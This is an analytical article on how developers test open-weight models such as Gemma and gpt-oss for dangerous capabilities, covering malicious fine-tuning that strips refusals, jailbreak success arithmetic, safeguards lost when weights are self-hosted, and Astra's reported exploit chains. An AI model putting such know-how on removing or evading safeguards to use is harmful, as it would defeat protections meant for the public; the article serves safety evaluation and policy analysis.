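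However, Google writes in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing", a phrase it also used to explain the streamlined testing of Gemma 3. Targeted testing seems inconsistent with testing identical to Gemini's, unless "the same" refers only to the tests for forbidden content.

Google's reason for checking Gemma 3's weapons knowledge applies more strongly to Gemma 4. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the largest Gemma 2 model scored 34.3 percent and the largest Gemma 3 model scored 42.4 percent. Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3 percent, helped by its new thinking mode. If the smaller improvement justified a test of weapons knowledge, the larger one did too, and readers would benefit from seeing the result.

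### The shortcut that Google used for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind justified the lighter testing of Gemma 3 with the heuristic that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones".

There is a good case for this. In-depth tests of dangerous capabilities take a lot of time from a small number of specialists. Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes, and testing each as thoroughly as a flagship would take those specialists away from the models most likely to be dangerous. If the strongest model can't help someone build a weapon, the company will usually learn nothing new from testing a much weaker one. Google also qualified its claim with "often", and it made an exception when it saw a reason for concern.

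The inference still assumes that the open model is weaker at every dangerous skill and that greater skill means greater danger. It also assumes that both models face the same kinds of users and modifications and have the same safeguards.

Judging an open model by tests of a stronger one also depends on someone having tested the stronger model thoroughly, and Google doesn't name that model in the Gemma 3 report. The strongest model in the report's main table of test scores is Gemini 2.0 Pro. But Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released only as an experimental model, according to a footnote. Google may have tested it extensively, or relied on a different model, but outsiders can't look up the evaluation that was supposed to cover Gemma 3.

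### Weaker overall and weaker at each skill

Gemma 3 27B scored below Gemini 2.0 Pro on all ten tests in that table, so Google had good grounds for calling it less capable. But the gaps varied a lot. Gemma answered 10.0 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, against 44.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro, while on a standard set of maths problems they scored 89.0 and 91.8 percent. Gemma 3 27B also beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, the previous generation's flagship, on both maths tests while losing to it on most of the others. An attacker may need only one capability, and a model that is weaker on average can still be about as good at it.

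None of those ten tests measures a dangerous skill directly. The Gemma 2 results do, but they don't rank the models consistently. Gemma 2 27B solved more of the public hacking challenges than Gemini 1.0 Ultra but fewer of Google's own. Both differences are small enough to be chance, which is a reason not to rely on a general ranking when two models are close. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro gives more support to judging an open model by tests of a stronger closed one. Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly worse than Gemma 2 27B at detecting vulnerable code, but it solved 28 more of the 76 public hacking challenges. This shortcut is therefore safer when the closed model is well ahead and the company has checked that lead on tests of the skill in question.

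A flagship's lead over open models also shrinks with time. Gemma 4 31B beats Gemini 2.0 Pro by about 20 points on GPQA Diamond and by 6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, although Gemma's thinking mode makes the comparison somewhat uneven. Google published Gemma 4's card in April 2026, about a year after releasing Gemma 3. By then, tests of Gemini 2.0 Pro could no longer have supported any conclusion about Gemma 4, and Google would have needed tests of a newer flagship, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026.

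The assumption that danger rises with skill is sound for weapons and hacking, since a model has to be good at these things to help much with them. It fails for ordinary behaviour. A small model may be worse at telling a harmful request from a harmless one, as the smaller gpt-oss was with requests about violent wrongdoing. Small models also make more factual errors, and Google's policy treats bad medical advice as a harm. Tests of a flagship's behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how a smaller sibling will behave. Google seems to accept this, because it tested Gemma 3 directly for policy violations and used the heuristic only to reduce its tests of dangerous capabilities.

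### Allowing for modifications

People who use Gemini send it prompts, while people who download Gemma can also retrain it. The useful comparison is therefore between the flagship and the open model after somebody has improved it. Let c_O be the open model's level of some dangerous skill, g the most that an attacker could add by modifying it, c_F the flagship's level, and T the threshold at which the company requires stronger safeguards. Testing the flagship is enough to clear the open model if:

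c_O + g ≤ c_F < T

Here are three invented cases on a scale from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 70.

| Case | Open model as released | Open model after modification | Flagship | Does the flagship's test clear the open model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 60 | Yes |
| B | 50 | 65 | 60 | No, because the modified model is stronger than the flagship |
| C | 50 | 55 | 75 | No, because the flagship is above the threshold |

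The open model stays below the threshold in all three cases, so releasing it would be acceptable by this standard. But the company could know this from the flagship's test only in case A. In the other two cases, it would have to test the open model itself.

The inference can be much stronger depending on how the company tests the flagship. If the testers use a version without refusals, give it good tools and have experts write the prompts, c_F will be close to the most anyone could get out of it. An attacker would then have to improve the weaker model a great deal to overtake it. If the testers instead measure the flagship as customers receive it, with its refusals and filters in place, c_F will be too low, because a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

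The company also needs to estimate g. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss by attacking the model itself, but neither the Gemma 3 report nor the Gemma 4 report describes such a test. And g can grow after release as people find better ways to fine-tune and better tools to attach to the model, so the company needs a margin for methods that don't exist yet.

### When the flagship crosses a threshold

A flagship can pass a safety review because it lacks a dangerous skill, or because safeguards stop people from exploiting one it has. If it lacks the skill, a weaker sibling probably does too. But if it passes because of safeguards on the company's servers, the pass isn't evidence that a sibling people run elsewhere is safe. This second situation is case C, and it has become more common since mid-2025.

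OpenAI reached this point in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the required safeguards. For biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and applied the label as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes the same decision, for the same reason, about the reasoning model in the next flagship.

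OpenAI released gpt-oss between those two launches. It was not confident that either of the newer closed models was below the threshold, so neither could have served as evidence that gpt-oss was safe in biology. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, they compared the result with o3, an older model.

Google's flagship models have come close to a cybersecurity threshold. Google calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and its framework requires tests of how near a model is to them, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policies. Google also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page from a service that tracks companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical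 level, and that Google kept its mitigations active.

Gemma 4 followed about six weeks after that card. Google could still have cleared it using the heuristic, since the flagship was below the critical level and a weaker model should have been as well. But c_F was now close to T, which left less room for measurement error or for a modification that added more than Google expected. Gemma had also become much better at relevant tasks. On problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, the largest model's rating rose from 110 for Gemma 3 to 2150 for Gemma 4. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests work at a computer's command line, its score rose from 4 to 36 percent. A published hacking score for Gemma 4, like the ones Google gave for Gemma 2, would show how much room was left.

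Google has since made its framework more gradual. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level, and an April 2026 addition introduces Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. More levels would help with open models if Google reported where each Gemma model stands on them, because "below critical" covers everything from a harmless model to one just short of the critical level.

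OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a flagship whose test results can't be used to show that a weaker model is safe. It met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because it could find and exploit unknown flaws. A model can also meet the threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In "Path to Astra", OpenAI reports that the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also broke out of an ordinary user account in a hardened operating system and took full control. OpenAI had deployed its first model at the High level for cybersecurity only that February.

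OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release, and it released Astra two days later, on 3 September 2026. That conclusion applies to the model together with its classifiers, its monitoring and the limits on who can use its strongest functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra work targeted both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

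Refusals are the only part of this arrangement that would be inside the weights if OpenAI published them, and they leak. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

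Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. OpenAI can notice repeated attempts on its own servers and restrict the account, but nobody would be tracking attempts on a downloaded copy.

A weaker open model could therefore pose more risk than a stronger closed one. Suppose a flagship's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 malicious users and an open sibling's stop none. If both models attract the same number of malicious users, the open one would have to be less than a hundredth as useful to each of them for the total harm to be lower. Many small models would meet that condition for advanced hacking, because they can't do it at all. Others might not, and the company would have to test them to find out.

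### The EU's version of the shortcut

European regulators have their own version of this inference, with more conditions. It appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers can follow this voluntary code, from 2025, to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

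Small open models may fall outside the chapter altogether. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, trained on 14 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (27 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴

That is less than a quarter of the threshold, though the estimate leaves out the computing used to run the teacher model. By the same method, a 31-billion-parameter model like the largest Gemma 4 would reach the threshold if trained on about 54 trillion tokens. The provision matters more for larger open models and as a standard to compare with Google's heuristic.

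The Code lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It applies this test to one risk at a time, so a model could qualify for biological weapons and fail to qualify for cyberattacks. The reference model must meet these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the chapter, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
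- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model has to meet a further set:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on short tests of both general ability and the specific dangerous skill, apart from negligible or immaterial differences.
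- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

Developers must also leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty. Google's heuristic covers only general capability. The Code adds most of what is missing: a test of the particular skill, a comparison of safeguards and a margin for error.

An open-weight model easily meets the condition on test scores if its closed sibling is stronger, but the other conditions are harder to meet. The Code lists a model's release strategy and how easily someone could remove its guardrails among the possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission also expects safeguards to withstand fine-tuning attacks, to a degree that suits how the developer distributes the model. A developer that compares an open model with a closed one therefore has to consider differences in both their release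 and their safeguards.

Whether the open model qualifies then depends on why the closed one was acceptable. If the closed model was too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards, losing them changes little, and a weaker open sibling could reasonably qualify. If the developer found the risk acceptable because of its classifiers and account bans, the open sibling lacks those protections and would fail the condition on safeguards, whatever its test scores. An open release could therefore use ChatGPT agent or Astra as a reference for some other risk, but hardly for the one that triggered the extra safeguards.

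A developer could avoid the mismatch by comparing one open model with another. The smallest Gemma 4 could plausibly qualify by reference to the largest, since people can download and modify both. A new generation is less likely to qualify by reference to the old one, because new models are usually better. Google also can't treat Gemma 4 as a revision of a model it has already assessed, because it states in its summary of the training data that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model.

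The Code lets developers use a model that was already on the market as a reference, even if it never went through the full assessment. This is a weakness, because the developer only needs to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds for thinking it unsafe. If nobody looked hard for a problem in the older model, it may go unnoticed in the newer one too.

If a model qualifies for the exemptions, its developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards or publish a summary of its safety report. Losing the access requirement matters little for an open model, because researchers can download it, but losing the evaluation requirement matters more than it would for a closed model, because evaluators' findings could stop the weights from spreading only before release.

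If a reference model loses its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. For an open model, those assessments would come too late to affect copies people have already downloaded.

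## Testing what an attacker could make of the open model

Google's published tests of Gemma cover the models as Google trained them. The developer of an open model also has to ask how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. A company that keeps its flagship model's weights on its own servers can largely avoid that question.

Ordinary tests can greatly understate the harm an attacker could do with an open model. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored about 0 percent because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, the model beat the expert score of roughly 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that developers of earlier open models, including the first Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests.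 The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends giving auditors full access to open models because they can't learn what a model could do after modification just by sending it prompts.

OpenAI estimated the modified model's skill, c_O + g in the earlier formula, by building such a model and testing it. It published the results in a malicious fine-tuning study alongside gpt-oss in August 2025.

### The assumed attacker

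OpenAI assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. It also assumed the attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could wouldn't need gpt-oss.

This is a generous budget. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, renting the chips for that long would cost about $4.2 million, which is about as much as the assumed attacker could spend on retraining the model. OpenAI doesn't report how much computing it used for its own attack.

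To simulate an attack, OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It then trained one version to use a web browser for difficult biology questions and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI released neither version and described the training only in outline.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the company didn't train a version of gpt-oss to maximise that capability. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was far from the framework's High level and that a little more training was unlikely to change this, because its training had already included many software and research tasks.

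To reach High in biology, a model must be able to meaningfully help a novice. No single test score shows whether it can, so OpenAI compared the retrained model with human experts and with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. For the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals. To estimate marginal risk, it also tested three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

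### Biology results

The table gives results for the biology version of gpt-oss-120b on the four main tests.

| Test | Expert score | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
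| Errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology even after this training. The model card shows o3 ahead on the second test as well. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, so a difference of about a point between their results isn't surprising.

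The retrained model performed nearly as well as o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI, and on average the model did about as well as o3. SecureBio also gave the model design tasks and had people try to misuse it. OpenAI reports that the model fell short of o3 in reliability and depth on this broader assessment.

Being slightly weaker than o3 is also only limited reassurance, because o3 was itself close to the High threshold. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, in which a model reads a laboratory procedure containing a serious error and has to work out how to fix it. Much of the case for placing these models below High therefore depended on their being poor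 at working out why an experiment had failed. This weakness is a real obstacle for a novice, and gpt-oss still fell short of the experts after OpenAI trained it specifically on this skill.

The comparison with other open models favoured gpt-oss. OpenAI used jailbreaks to get past the other models' refusals but didn't fine-tune those models, and it tested them mostly without web browsing. Even so, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and a fairer comparison would probably have made them look stronger.

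The finding also depended on timing. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main comparison, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss about three to five points better than that model with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the retrained model's lead over other open models would have looked larger. In the version published at a 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

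Wallace and colleagues also tested whether reducing the biology in the training data had an effect. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it applied the GPT-4o filters and also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It had not halved this text for o4-mini, so the researchers removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way and compared the two models. Gpt-oss did no worse in biology than expected from its general ability.

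*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion about halving the amount of ordinary biology text, which is the difference Wallace and colleagues describe. They don't say that o4-mini was trained without the weapons filters, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether those filters work.

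### Hacking results

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept a set of professional challenges for the final test. It measured pass@12, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts solves a challenge. The hacking version scored 3 percentage points below o3. It did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error.

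A harder test used five scenarios on a simulated computer network that required a model to plan an attack and link several steps. No model solved any scenario unaided. OpenAI says in the model card that hints didn't help, but Wallace and colleagues imply that hints sometimes did. The Safety Advisory Group again concluded that the model was below High.

Retraining improved gpt-oss much less at hacking than at biology. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing produced useful information there only 4 percent of the time. Most of its failures at hacking came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools and abandoning promising approaches too soon.

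The researchers tried other ways to improve the score, including training on successful attempts by an internal predecessor of o3 and having the model propose several next steps and choose the best. None raised the score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, the researchers fitted this formula to the scores on the professional challenges:

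pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α adjusts for repeated attempts often failing in the same way. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. Suppose p is 0.1 and the attacker makes twelve attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 72 percent if α is 1 and about 31 percent if α is 0.5.

By this method, the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach a score of 75 percent. Wallace and colleagues think that many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers, but would deter an attacker trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Their estimate is rough because it extends a curve far beyond the number of attempts they ran.

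### What OpenAI could reuse

OpenAI already had much of what it needed from work on its closed models.

| Part of the study | Reused | New for gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Training system | Reinforcement learning system for the o-series models | |
| Removing refusals | Process already used on ChatGPT agent | A gpt-oss without refusals |
| Biology training | Internal biology data and browsing data from Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool | A biology attacker model and added data on errors in lab protocols |
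| Hacking training | | A hacking attacker model |
| Evaluations | Most of the biology and hacking tests | TroubleshootingBench |
| Comparisons | o3 | Three rival open models |
| Judgement | Preparedness Framework and Safety Advisory Group | Outside review of the fine-tuning method |

Even some of the new work relied on closed models. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into lab protocols for the training data, and to list websites that had solutions to the hacking challenges so that OpenAI could block them. It also rehearsed the attack on o4-mini, and the outside reviewers commented on those early results.

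TroubleshootingBench was probably the most laborious addition. Scientists wrote out more than 100 procedures they had used in the laboratory that weren't available online. OpenAI kept 52 of them, each with three questions about an error, and twelve experts with PhDs answered a set of questions to provide the human scores. The test was "uncontaminated", meaning models could not have seen its answers in training. OpenAI can also use it on closed models, and has already run it on o3, so work done for the open model benefits the closed ones too.

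OpenAI hasn't published the cost of the study, so outsiders can't calculate how much it saved by reusing earlier work. The saving must have been large, because the training system, the older tests and the staff who understood them would have taken years to assemble, while gpt-oss needed only two specialised training runs, one new test and some extra comparisons. OpenAI already removed refusals from its closed models to measure what they could do, but it had never needed to train the flagship further to make it as dangerous as possible in a particular field.

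The test was also more convincing because OpenAI reused the system that trains its best reasoning models. A study like this can only rule out danger from attackers whose methods are no better than the tester's, and few attackers have a comparable system. A small company with weaker methods might run the same kind of study cheaply, fail to make its model dangerous and be falsely reassured, when the result only showed the limits of its own skill at fine-tuning.

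### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to review the method before release. The reviewers saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and spent an hour asking the researchers questions.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as high urgency. In response, OpenAI added training data on protocol errors, built TroubleshootingBench, updated an old virology test and tried stronger software for directing the hacking model. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had made the models look better than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again.

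OpenAI declined three high-urgency recommendations. One was that in every evaluation, the model should make several attempts at each step and keep the best. OpenAI had tried this on some evaluations and expected little improvement from extending it to the rest. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold assessment because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured something its other tests did not.

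The third concerned attackers who use open and closed models together. They could put most questions to a stronger closed model and save gpt-oss for the ones the closed model refuses. The reviewers wanted OpenAI to measure how well this combination would do. OpenAI answered that the measurement would reveal little, because most of its test questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones and closed models rarely refuse them. That's a fair description of the tests, but the risk remains unmeasured, because real attackers ask questions that closed models do refuse, and those are where an open model without refusals would help them most.

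METR's account is more reserved than OpenAI's. METR made 17 of the recommendations and writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of them, though METR's table adds up to 8. It considers five of its six high-urgency requests implemented and the other, for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't reveal what they are or how it chose them. Readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but without the thresholds they can't check that it was below High.

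The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and be achievable within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and then releases the result publicly. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says these terms didn't change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed one reference to differences between the early draft and the published study.

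### How well the result has aged

The study measured how dangerous OpenAI could make gpt-oss with mid-2025 methods, and the hacking result looks especially likely to become outdated. If poor time management and clumsy tool use limited the model's score, better agent software could raise it without any new hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues used simple software and note that other researchers had got better results by dividing a task among several agents.

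They also didn't try training the model on the documents that the weapons filters had removed, which they acknowledge might make it more dangerous than reinforcement learning alone would. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied regained almost all their lost performance when fine-tuned on the missing data. A language model might not, but someone could test this directly on gpt-oss.

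The study's coverage was also limited. Gpt-oss handles only text, so OpenAI left out virology questions that depend on images. A novice might well want to show a model a photograph of a failed experiment, so a later open model that accepts images would need to be tested on those questions. OpenAI calls the category "biological and chemical", but all five tests the model card lists under it are about biology. OpenAI also ran the attack only on the larger gpt-oss model.

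No outside group appears to have published a later estimate of what gpt-oss can do after malicious fine-tuning. In the closest independent work, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, then tested their knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. They call the resulting difference in dangerous capability the safety gap, and found that it grows with model size. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap it measures in its smallest open model will be the same in its largest.

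### Whether other developers run this test

There is now wide agreement that developers should test what an attacker could make of an open model before releasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release" and cites OpenAI's study as an example. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. The framework also recommends repeating the affected tests whenever a developer materially changes the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use. A developer following that recommendation couldn't rely on an old fine-tuning study for its next open model.

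*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of an open model. It adds that researchers still don't know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Casper and colleagues found that the leading developers of open models in 2025 generally didn't report tests of tampering. As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have published a study comparable to OpenAI's. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but they don't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

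The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says Google shares models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Retraining by an attacker is clearly foreseeable, so Google may have tested for it privately, though it has published no such test. Google would have many of OpenAI's advantages in running one, including its own system for training reasoning models and its own tests of dangerous capabilities from Gemini.

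The need for such tests has grown since OpenAI ran its study. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated in November 2025 that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so by that estimate open models should have caught up with it. A developer releasing one of them can't reassure the public by showing that the retrained model is weaker than o3. It would have to compare the model with a newer closed one, but OpenAI and Google have since released flagships that reached or approached the companies' own danger thresholds.

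## Safeguards that do not travel with the weights

Flagship models that reach their developers' danger thresholds depend on system-level safeguards, which an open model can't inherit because they aren't in the weights. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI warns that in some contexts "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections in its own products.

### One harmful request in two systems

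The table compares how a closed product and a copy of gpt-oss on the user's own computer handle a request for help making a pathogen spread more easily. The description of the closed product is based largely on OpenAI's account of its safeguards for systems such as GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent.

| Check | Closed product | Self-hosted gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person needs an account, and the company may limit the strongest functions to approved users | Missing: anyone can download the weights |
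| Topic screening | A small, fast classifier flags the conversation as biology | Missing |
| The model's own training | The model probably refuses | Present, unless someone has trained it away |
| Answer screening | A slower reasoning model compares the answer with a detailed policy, and the system can block it | Missing |
| Account review | The company can notice repeated attempts and ban the user | Missing: OpenAI doesn't receive the conversation |
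| Later fixes | The company can change the classifier or the model for every user at once | Missing: the copy stays as it is |

The self-hosted copy keeps only one of the six checks. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 5 percent of such requests, and the classifiers miss 10 percent of those answers. The closed product then lets through a harmful answer to one request in 200 (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), while the self-hosted copy does so for one in 20. If fine-tuning raised the model's failure rate to 25 percent, the rates would be one in 40 for the closed product and one in four for the self-hosted copy. The classifiers probably help less than this, since a disguised request that fools the model may fool them too, but two models with the same refusal rate can still carry very different risks in use.

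A company that hosts gpt-oss can rebuild most of the missing checks, because its customers reach the model only through its servers. Tools for rebuilding them help when the operator is honest and some users aren't, but they don't stop attackers who run the model themselves and can leave the tools out.

### Classifiers that operators can run themselves

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. A traditional safety classifier is trained on thousands of labelled examples without the policy behind the labels, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. Safety Reasoner takes both the policy and the message as input and reasons about how the policy applies before classifying the message. OpenAI trained it by rewarding classifications that matched those of human experts.

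Gpt-oss-safeguard works the same way, and it comes in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. A gaming forum could write a policy that bans posts advertising cheats but allows complaints about cheaters, and revise it the same day if the model misapplied it. OpenAI has also published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. They cover six subjects, including dangerous challenges and romantic or violent role-play.

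The accuracy figures come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the internal test, the model applies several policies to each text and gets credit only if every verdict is right. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets.

| Model | Internal test, all policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
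|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores on the internal test understate how accurately the models judge individual policies. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only about 47 percent of the time (0.86⁵), if its errors were independent. The open tool is close to OpenAI's internal classifier on the public datasets and about six points behind on the harder internal test. An operator can therefore get most of the internal classifier's accuracy, and the smaller version of the open tool loses very little. Plain gpt-oss would be a noticeably worse classifier.

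Running cost is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of total computing in some of its recent launches, which adds about 19 percent to the computing used for everything else (16 / 84). It keeps the cost down by using small classifiers to select messages for closer review, and sometimes by checking an answer while the user is already reading it. An operator who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets the reasoning model but has to find or build the small classifiers. The larger version also needs an 80-gigabyte graphics card, as gpt-oss-120b does, so running both at full size means buying or renting a second card. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator facing one serious and well-defined risk might do better to train a classifier for it.

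Google's current equivalent covers less. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter classifier that Google fine-tuned from Gemma 3, training it only in English. It checks images for sexual, dangerous and violent content. The first ShieldGemma, built on Gemma 2, checked text. In all three categories, ShieldGemma 2 had the highest F1 score of the four models compared on Google's own test images. For dangerous content it scored 93.7, against 91.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 84.2 for the Gemma model it came from.

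ShieldGemma 2 scored higher on F1 because it raised fewer false alarms, but it missed about eight times as many dangerous images as GPT-4o mini. It caught 91.9 percent of them, while GPT-4o mini caught 99.0 percent. An operator worried mainly about missed images would want to lower the score at which the classifier flags an image. Gemma 4 also accepts video, and its two smallest versions accept audio, but ShieldGemma 2 wasn't built to check either.

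It is hard to tell how many operators use these tools. OpenAI names SafetyKit, ROOST, Tomoro and the chat platform Discord as early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard. That shows some interest from specialists in online safety, but it is little evidence of what ordinary businesses running gpt-oss do. Download counts don't show whether a classifier is switched on. According to its support page, OpenAI doesn't receive data from self-hosted models or give technical help with them, so it can't directly see which safeguards people have added.

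OpenAI's report also describes a case in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, even though OpenAI had written the safety policies and designed the original training itself. It made gpt-oss-safeguard by training gpt-oss further on a task meant to improve safety, then tested it as a chatbot in case anyone used it that way. Both sizes did worse than the original gpt-oss in nine of the eleven categories of harmful conversation. On violent wrongdoing, the smaller model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 25.6 to 34.3 percent. OpenAI advises against using these models for chat, so the loss may do little harm in practice.

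### How harmless training weakens refusals

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to* that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove a model's safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakened it too.

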